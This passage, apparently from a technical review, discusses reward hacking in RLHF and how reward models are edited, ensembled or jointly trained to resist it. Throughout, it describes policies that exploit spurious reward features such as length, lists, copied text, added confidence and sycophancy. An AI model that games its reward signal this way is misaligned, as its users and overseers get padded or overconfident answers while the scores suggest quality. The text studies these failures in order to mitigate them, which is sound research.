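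Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. Factual accuracy rose throughout, and the three eventually settled into a balance. Human raters preferred the resulting answers in 30.5% of cases, and those from a policy trained on a single overall preference score in 24.5%.

The balance was sensitive to the weights. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The share of sentences that the factuality model classified as free of errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of passages that the relevance model accepted fell from 64% to 43%. Neither setting was clearly wrong, and Wu and colleagues present the choice of weights as a way to suit different users.

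Removing a component altogether did produce a takeover. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the completeness score almost tripled, because the policy had learned to copy large amounts of text from the source passages. Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short, direct answers that scored very well for relevance but often contained invented facts. Each learned reward had its own easy way to score well, which the other components had been limiting.

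## Does removing a spurious direction solve the problem or move it?

Changing the mixing weights cannot help when every head in a mixture contains the same spurious direction. A developer who can find that direction can instead remove it from the reward vector w. This changes only the last layer of the reward model and requires no retraining.

### Zero weight does not mean zero movement

Let v be the suspect direction, scaled to length 1. The part of w that lies along v is (w · v)v. Subtracting it, which researchers call projecting v out of the reward head, gives

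w′ = w − (w · v)v.

Now w′ · v = 0, so changing a response along v alone no longer changes its score.

The policy can still move along v after the edit. With normally distributed features, as derived earlier, optimisation shifts the average response by Σw′/β, so the shift along v is v · Σw′/β. This is zero only if the edited score is uncorrelated with v across the policy's responses, which w′ · v = 0 does not guarantee.

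In this invented example, responses differ in quality, length and confidence (how certain they sound), all measured in standard deviations. Longer responses tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3. They also tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, because hedging adds words. Quality and confidence are uncorrelated. People want only quality, but the reward model gives weight to all three. The table shows how far each average rises at β = 1.

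| Reward | Weights on quality, length, confidence | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Length projected out | 1, 0, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Length held constant | 1, −0.21, 0.3 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.36 |

As in the earlier quality-and-length example, responses still get somewhat longer when the weight on length is zero, and keeping length constant requires a small negative weight. The projection also makes responses more confident, although the weight on confidence is still 0.3. Under the original reward, the preference for length had been cancelling the preference for confidence. Holding length constant raises confidence a little further.

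*ODIN* (2024), an early attempt to remove the effect of length, aimed for zero correlation between reward and length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model with two heads on shared features, pushing one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. They discarded the length head before optimising a policy. This approach requires training a reward model for the purpose, whereas the 2026 methods edit reward models that are already trained.

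### HARVE: directions from the reward model's mistakes

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of a good response and a "hacked" version with one planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw, it keeps the pairs in which the reward model scored the hacked version higher. It averages the shift in features from good to hacked across these pairs and scales the result to length 1 to get the direction for that flaw. It then takes the three or four types that the model handles worst and subtracts α times the part of w that lies in the space their directions span.

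At α = 1 this is ordinary projection, but Liu, Bo and colleagues chose a larger value for all eight reward models, between 1.10 and 2.50. Above 1, the edited model penalises what it used to reward. At α = 2.5, the value for RM-Mistral 7B, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the old reward. A value above 1 is not necessarily a mistake, since holding length constant in the example above requires α = 1.21. But they chose α by how well the edited model ranked existing responses, which doesn't measure how a policy trained on that model would change.

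Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs. For 784 of them, on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the good responses and GPT-5-mini wrote hacked versions of almost the same length. On new pairs with the targeted flaws, average accuracy over the eight models rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning with the same kind of examples reached 69.6%. (The paper gives HARVE's average gain as 21.1 points, but its results for individual models average 24.0.)

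Accuracy on the untargeted flaws rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points, although the paper's text describes an improvement for all eight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, seven of the eight averages rose, but some of the scores behind them fell. GRM-Llama 3B improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. RM-Bench influenced the choice of α, so it is not a fully independent test.

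A further experiment shows that removing the most obvious candidate direction can reduce accuracy. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated a general style direction by comparing the longest good responses with the shortest. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, and by 15.4 points for InternLM2 1.8B. Removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7 points.

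All of these results concern rankings. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not optimise a policy against an edited reward, which they list as a limitation.

### BiasReducer: a direction for each attribute

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji use, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user without good reason). It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a feature vector from a limited number of active components, and ties one component to each attribute. The training signals for length are word counts and rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response.

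They then calculate C, the covariance between the features and a component's activation, over a large set of responses. The edit is

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

At λ = 1, the edited score has no covariance with that component on those responses. If the component were just the position along v, C would be Σv, and zero covariance would be exactly the condition for stopping movement along v.

But the edit can make another bias worse, because C includes everything that accompanies the attribute. In the three-feature example, editing out length this way changes the weights to 0.69, −0.03 and 0.61. Length stays constant, but the weight on confidence doubles and confidence rises by 0.62, twice as much as under plain projection. BiasReducer-M can also edit confidence, since it combines up to four edits.

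The size of each edit also varies. For each attribute, Liu, Miao and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than two points. Given a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, without using data on which responses people preferred. For one reward model, the length edit had λ = 0.5 on one benchmark and 1.5 on another, so the edited score often had some correlation with length.

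The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The fine-tuned versions are the better of two training-based alternatives.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The gain depended heavily on the direction of the edit. When Liu, Miao and colleagues replaced C with the vector that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the attribute, the gain from one edit fell to 0.4–0.6 points on every benchmark.

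These benchmarks favour any edit that lowers the reward for style. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other one was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would be right every time. A higher score there could therefore mean that an edit either removed the preference for length or reversed it. The two-point limit on ordinary comparisons gives some protection against a severe reversal.

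Unlike HARVE, BiasReducer also has results from optimised policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO, using either the original RM-Mistral 7B or the edited version as the reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality, 1–10 | Too verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
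| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering judged quality. Best-of-n gave a similar result. With 256 draws from Qwen3-4B, the edit shortened the average chosen response from 265 words to 228 and left its quality unchanged. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the differences are only four and eight responses out of 100. The judge was also told to mark unsupported confidence, but Liu, Miao and colleagues report no results for it.

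### When length correction goes too far

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether current reward models still favour length. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer and with a padded version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. They also tested their own edit, which projects out the average difference between padded and concise answers. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one.

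| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Concise, after edit | Padded, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the familiar bias towards long answers. The other four have the opposite bias, so they choose a wrong answer more often when the correct one is long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the models' developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. That is plausible, but they had no versions of the same models trained without the curation for comparison. Their own edit closed most of the gap for three of the four.

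They also tested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a 2025 method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the result. Pooled over all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, three reward models that had favoured longer responses within a prompt favoured shorter ones after calibration, and a fourth favoured shorter ones more strongly than before.

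On the mathematics problems, the calibration almost removed DeBERTa's preference for longer solutions, but it made the other four reward models, which had been nearly neutral on length, favour longer solutions. When AllenAI-Llama chose the best of 64 answers, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after calibration. Whether the condition v · Σw′ = 0 holds therefore depends on which responses Σ describes. A correction that satisfies it for a pooled dataset can fail for the responses that a policy chooses between.

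### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also wrote a more general critique, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They argue that correcting one bias leaves the pressure to raise the reward in place, so optimisation shifts to whatever other spurious features the reward model still favours. They classify corrections by comparing two policies optimised with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward.

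| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| No change | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They use five categories, counting both kinds of substitution as one. They also add the label "audit-distribution sensitivity" for corrections whose category depends on the dataset used to estimate them.

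The right-hand column of these definitions covers a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made responses less sycophantic would count as contaminated. Comparing policies at equal β can also make a correction look worse than it is. In the first example, projecting out length lowers the rise in quality from 1.30 to 1.00 and makes responses more confident, which counts as harmful substitution. But the edited reward varies less, so at the same β the policy moves only 0.55 nats instead of 1.26. If both policies move 1.26 nats, quality rises by 1.52 under the edited reward, and the same edit counts as a contaminated success. Lamparth and colleagues recognise this problem and ask researchers to report how much a correction changes the scale of the reward.

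### Why a benchmark cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response. They construct four starting policies that lead to the four outcomes while the test responses, the reward model, the correction and the true reward stay the same.

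The three-feature example becomes a case of this kind if we change only the correlations among the starting policy's responses. The original weights are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the correction sets the weight on length to zero.

| Length and quality | Length and confidence | Rise in quality, before and after | Rise in confidence, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3 | Successful mitigation |
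| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0, 0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3, 1.0 | 0, 0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | 1.3, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3 | Overcorrection |

The edited reward model gets the same score in all four rows on a benchmark of stored responses because, as in standard reward-model benchmarks, the test responses do not come from the policy. A developer can sample from the starting policy to measure these correlations and predict at least the early movement.

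According to a second theorem, measuring the true reward and the other spurious features under both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the categories.

### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also replaced one problem with another in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-Llama 8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, but accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty,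 training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

The explanation is less certain. Skywork-Llama rewards confidence heavily. Fein and colleagues found that, across four question sets, it scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated flatly in at most 10% of cases. But a length penalty alone could also make a policy more confident, because dropping caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer. Training on the length penalty without the reward model would show how much of the change comes from optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. The fall in accuracy is also far larger than the rise in confidence, and some of it may come from having less room to work out an answer.

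Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, though there was reason to expect it might. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

They also reviewed 30 published corrections. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 showed a rise under an optimised policy but didn't track a stated set of other biases. The other 13 didn't measure the true reward of a policy, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. The survey therefore shows that successful mitigation is largely unproven, not that substitution is common.

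### What would count as a cure

The decisive test compares two policies that start from the same model, one optimised against the original reward and one against the edited reward. If the edit solves the problem, the second policy has a higher true reward and its other known biases are no worse. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting policies from two different model families. The example above suggests comparing the policies at equal KL divergence as well as equal β. The tests should also include questions that need a long or confident answer, because a reversed bias can look like a solution when the shorter or more cautious response is always right.

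BiasReducer's GRPO experiment comes closest to this standard. It measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy in policies from two families, but it lacks figures for confidence and for how far each policy moved. Even a complete test would cover only the biases that someone thought to measure.

### The reply from those who edit reward models

The best defence of editing is that the alternative is an unedited reward model with a known bias, so an edit can be worth making even if it leaves some bias behind. Policies trained with BiasReducer's edited reward gave shorter responses of at least about the same quality.

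Defenders of editing can also point out that the training experiment on substitution did not use an edited reward head. It used a fixed penalty per token, which nobody had fitted to the reward model's actual preference for length. When Fein and colleagues used their edit to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with the other four models hardly changed, so the edit removed most of the correlation without making answers less correct.

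If a second bias appears, a developer can edit that one out too. After Fein and colleagues projected out a direction for hedging, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 47% to 76% of cases. Removing several directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Repeating the GRPO experiment with both length and hedging edited out of Skywork-Llama would test this approach directly.

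The reply is weakest for biases that share a direction with something useful. Fein and colleagues tried to project out agreement with the user. On mathematics questions AllenAI-Llama could otherwise answer, the edited model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 89% of the time, up from 76%. On questions it had got wrong, it agreed with a user's correct suggestion only 28% of the time, down from 96%. With other models and question sets, the edit often reduced harmful agreement but usually reduced helpful agreement more. BiasReducer's lower sycophancy rates suggest a different edit might do better, but they are based on a handful of responses and a different definition of sycophancy.

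## Does combining more reward models or heads protect against reward hacking?

Editing a reward model works only if someone has found the spurious direction. Combining several reward models might also protect against flaws that nobody has identified, as long as responses that exploit one model don't exploit the others.

Developers combine scores for two reasons. They may train several reward models on the same preferences and pool the scores, which can cancel random errors and so give a better estimate of one quantity. They may also add a component that measures something other than overall preference, such as correctness, because it can supply information that the original comparisons lacked.

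### What averaging removes

Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus two errors. One error is the same in every model, perhaps because they all learned from annotators who liked long answers. The other is independent across models, perhaps because each saw the data in a different order. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5, averaging k models leaves an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k, because averaging shrinks only the independent error.

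| Models averaged | Error variance | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In the linear setting described earlier, the gain in true reward at a given KL divergence is proportional to this correlation. Combining five models therefore makes the gain 12% larger than with one model, and combining any number makes it at most about 15% larger. A reward model with neither error would make it 41% larger.

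### Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

An average can still be high because one model's score is far too high. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the k scores:

R(x,y) = min over i of r_i(x,y).

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models:

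R(x,y) = mean of r_i(x,y) − λ × variance of r_i(x,y).

The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| One model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| All five overrate it | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

Both cautious rules reject the response that only one model overrates, but no rule rejects the one that all five overrate.

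Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble combined five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

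With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three ways of pooling the proxies raised the final gold score above a typical single model's, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious pooling rules showed no over-optimisation, but the third, averaging, did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy was trained on their average, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the average was therefore moving towards responses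 on which the models disagreed.

This design can't reveal biases in the labels because the gold model both labelled the data and judged the results. With human labels, every member of an ensemble could learn the same annotator biases.

Using the lowest score instead of the average makes the reward noisier when the models disagree equally about all responses. In the earlier example, the lowest of five scores would have an error variance of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the average, because the minimum depends heavily on one model's error. Taking the minimum helps when the models disagree more about bad responses than good ones, as they may with small proxies and noisy labels.

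### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward model ensembles on human preferences and varied how much the members had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "fine-tune ensemble" had five members from the same pretraining run, while each member of a "pretrain ensemble" came from a different run.

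The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about new responses. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, on both summaries and chat. Models from the same pretraining run rated each other's chosen responses more highly than models from other runs did. Members of a fine-tune ensemble, which share a pretraining run, therefore tend to overrate the same responses.

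On summaries of Reddit posts, with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used the average score, and a larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the results. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, though on chat its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

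The rule for combining scores made little difference. Averaging was usually the best or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller models on summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the scores on a common scale before taking a minimum or median, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a model's zero point for each prompt. If one of five models scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, its score is always the minimum, and the other four have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

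During PPO training, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles. It was also more common when PaLM 2 was the judge than when the judge had been trained on the same preference data as the proxy reward models. A judge that shares the proxies' training data can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

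Some exploits worked on every member of a pretrain ensemble:

- On chat, about half of the optimised policy's answers were lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were.
- On Reddit posts, summaries became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original.
- With a reward for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong.

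The lists are the most surprising case. Annotators chose them no more often than they rejected them, yet five separately pretrained models learned to reward lists or something correlated with them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

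### Averaging parameters instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score a response as a single model does. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, because unrelated networks can store the same knowledge in different places. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, the learning rate and other settings, and the checkpoint each model started from.

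They also give a simplified argument for why averaging parameters might be better than averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. The feature affects a model's score through two layers, one that detects it and one that counts it towards the score. In a single run both layers use the feature or neither does, so averaging the scores gives it a weight of p. Averaging the parameters multiplies each layer's contribution by p, so the feature's weight is p².

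A feature that 20% of runs learn then has a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2, while one that 90% of runs learn has 0.81 instead of 0.9. Quirks of particular runs, such as memorised labelling errors, therefore almost disappear. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, whether or not it is spurious. If every run learned to reward length, that reward would become more prominent relative to the features that averaging had reduced. The argument also implies that useful features lose weight if only a few runs learn them.

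Experiments on Reddit summaries supported the claim about memorisation. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and found that averaging the reward models' parameters reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than averaging their scores did. Averaging parameters was also more accurate on summaries from other language models.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The reward measured by a larger control model still rose and then collapsed, but it collapsed later as more models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse without raising the peak, possibly because the extra four were less accurate. Ramé and colleagues compared parameter averaging only with ensembles of two models, to limit the computing resources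 needed.

The win rates came from PaLM-L, the language model that had also labelled the training comparisons, so the evaluation would not have detected a bias in the labels. The same was true of Coste and colleagues' experiments.

### Merging experts into one model

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, produce the variety inside a single reward model. They copy each of its feed-forward layers eight times to make eight "experts". One expert processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. For each token, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the remaining 25%. After training the model on preferences, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train. An ensemble of four takes four times as long both to train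 and to run.

With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, an ordinary reward model's gold score rose early in PPO and then collapsed. The merged models' gold scores peaked higher, then also declined, but ended well above the ordinary model's. GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies. The table shows results for the version with six routed experts.

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
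| Policy before PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble of four, average | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble of four, lowest score | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble of four, uncertainty-weighted | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The method did at least as well as an ensemble and took a quarter of the compute to run. But its lead over the average of four models was small, and the version with four routed experts lost to that average, 11.8% to 17.1%. Even the best policy beat its starting policy only slightly more often than it lost to it.

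It is also unclear whether merging prevents hacking. With six routed experts, the merged model's gold score peaked and then fell, while the same model without merging generally kept improving. Lowering the permanent expert's share from 75% to 10% brought back clear reward hacking. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so these curves can't show errors that came from that data.

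### Training one model to be pessimistic

An ensemble of five samples only five of the many reward models that would fit the same comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for a model that fits the comparisons while giving low scores to whatever a policy would exploit. They solve

min over r, max over π: V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + βL(r).

Here V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to policy π, L(r) is the Bradley-Terry penalty on the preference data, and β, which is separate from the KL coefficient, sets how closely r must fit that data. In each round, best-of-n sampling picks the responses that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to those of reference responses, unless that would contradict the preference data too much.

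An example with two responses shows that pessimism has a larger effect when there are fewer comparisons. Suppose the policy can give answer A or answer B, the reference policy always gives B, and A won 80% of N comparisons between them. An ordinary reward model predicts that people choose A 80% of the time. Setting the derivative of the pessimistic objective to zero gives a prediction of 0.8 − 1/(βN), with a floor of 0.5 because at that point the policy no longer gains anything by choosing A. With β = 0.1, the prediction is 79% after 1,000 comparisons, 70% after 100 and 50% after 20.

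Pessimism therefore discounts a preference more when less data supports it. This protects against overrated responses that nobody has compared, but not against a bias in the comparisons. If A won those 1,000 comparisons only because it was padded, pessimism barely lowers the reward for padding.

On Reddit summaries, switching best-of-n to the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO against the pessimistic model with no KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from its starting point but still performed about as well as, or better than, policies from several leading methods. On film reviews, where they knew the true reward, the policy trained this way did much better than the alternatives. These results suggest that a KL penalty may be unnecessary when the reward model is suitably pessimistic.

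### Teaching one model two tasks

The combinations discussed so far use models that all estimate the same preference. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of human judgement in one network. A preference head learns from pairwise comparisons, and five attribute heads learn from the HelpSteer2 ratings. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the mean squared error of the predicted ratings.

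Both terms adjust the shared features. A comparison shows only which response somebody preferred, so many different features could explain it. If the network also has to predict correctness and coherence, it has to represent them, and the preference head can then use them. The comparisons also help the attribute heads, which have far fewer ratings to learn from. After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of the two.

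Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems in support. According to the first, if overall preference and the attribute ratings are positively correlated, then for every response

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

for some constants c and ε. A high preference score would then guarantee reasonable attribute scores. But the guarantee can be empty. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, preference scores of 4 and 6 guarantee attribute scores of only 0 and 1, so the response with the lower preference score could still have the higher attribute score. In the proof, ε grows as the features' variation in the direction where they vary least gets smaller, and a network with thousands of features usually has directions with hardly any variation. The proof also treats the features as fixed, so it would apply equally to attribute heads that someone added after training. It therefore doesn't show that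 joint training constrains the preference head.

The second theorem is closer to the intuition. Two tasks provide more information about the shared parameters than one, so the estimates vary less between datasets. Joint training should therefore reduce random error, as averaging does. But the proof assumes that the errors average out to zero with enough data, so the theorem doesn't cover a bias that both kinds of judgement share.

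### What the attribute ratings added

Zhang and colleagues compared joint training with an ensemble of three ordinary reward models. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, with the joint model scored using only its preference head.

| Base model | Comparisons | One model | Ensemble of three | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.2% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
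| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

Adding a second kind of label improved accuracy more than adding two more estimates of the same preference, especially when comparisons were scarce. However, the joint models were trained on extra data, which came from HelpSteer2 in the smaller setting and from ratings by GPT models in the larger one.

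Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model resists hacking, so the optimisation experiments matter more. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2B for both the policy and the reward models, training the reward models on one preference dataset and taking the policy's prompts from another. They tested PPO with no KL penalty and best-of-n with n up to 405, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For this test they kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra responses.

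The joint model beat all the alternatives, and its gold score rose under both PPO and best-of-n. Its preference head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads, so most of the benefit seems to come from the features, not from averaging the scores. ODIN, which separates quality from length, improved modestly under best-of-n but got worse under PPO.

When the two models were trained separately and their scores averaged, the gold score rose steadily under PPO, but the combination did worse than the ordinary preference model alone under best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues blame the separate attribute model, which had little training data and scored responses inaccurately.

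With Mistral 7B as the reward model, the ordinary model showed no clear hacking on the new prompts, so joint training had less to prevent, but the joint model still performed better. In another test, with GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained with PPO on the joint model's preference head beat those trained on an ordinary reward model 71% to 76% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the five attributes during training. Training the policy against the ordinary reward model raised its scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training it against the joint model's preference head raised all five. However, the scores came from the joint model's own attribute heads, which use the same features as its preference head. A policy that exploited those features could raise all five scores at once.

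The paper's best-known result is that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on RewardBench while a 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8, a gap that could easily be chance. Both models learned from HelpSteer2 ratings, but the smaller one also learned from 40,000 comparisons and used its attribute heads with a gating network. The larger model scored higher on safety and reasoning. The comparison shows that joint training can make a small model's rankings competitive, but it does not test whether a policy can exploit the model.

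### When another component helps

A simple calculation can show when a new component helps and when it does damage. Suppose the existing score is the true reward plus an error, each with variance 1, so the score's correlation with the true reward is 0.71. The new component is also the true reward plus an error. The table gives the correlation between the combined score and the true reward.

| Error in the new component | Equal weights | Best weights |
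|---|---|---|
| Same size, unrelated to the old error | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Same size, correlation of 0.8 with the old error | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Same size, correlation of −0.8 with the old error | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine times the variance, unrelated to the old error | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Adding a reward model that is nearly a copy of the existing one gives almost no extra protection against reward hacking. This applies to an ensemble whose members are fine-tuned from the same pretraining run. Summing ArmoRM's heads should also give little protection, because they are highly correlated.

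The best reward model to add is one whose errors are in the opposite direction from the first model's. For example, Wu and colleagues combined completeness and relevance rewards, one of which favoured long answers and the other short ones.

A weak component can make the combination worse than the original model. The noisy component in the last row lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.53 with equal weights, but raises it slightly with a ninth of the weight. This may be why the separately trained attribute model did harm under best-of-n. The right weight depends on each component's accuracy, and it can change as the policy moves towards responses that one component scores inaccurately.

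These correlations describe responses from the starting policy. Under heavy optimisation, it matters more whether the policy can find a response that one component overrates by a wide margin. In a sum, one such error is enough to produce a high total reward, so every new component without an upper limit on its score gives the policy another thing to exploit. Taking the minimum requires the policy to exploit every component at once, but it is appropriate only when the scores are on the same scale and estimate the same thing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum across separate goals such as brevity and correctness did not prevent the easiest component from dominating.

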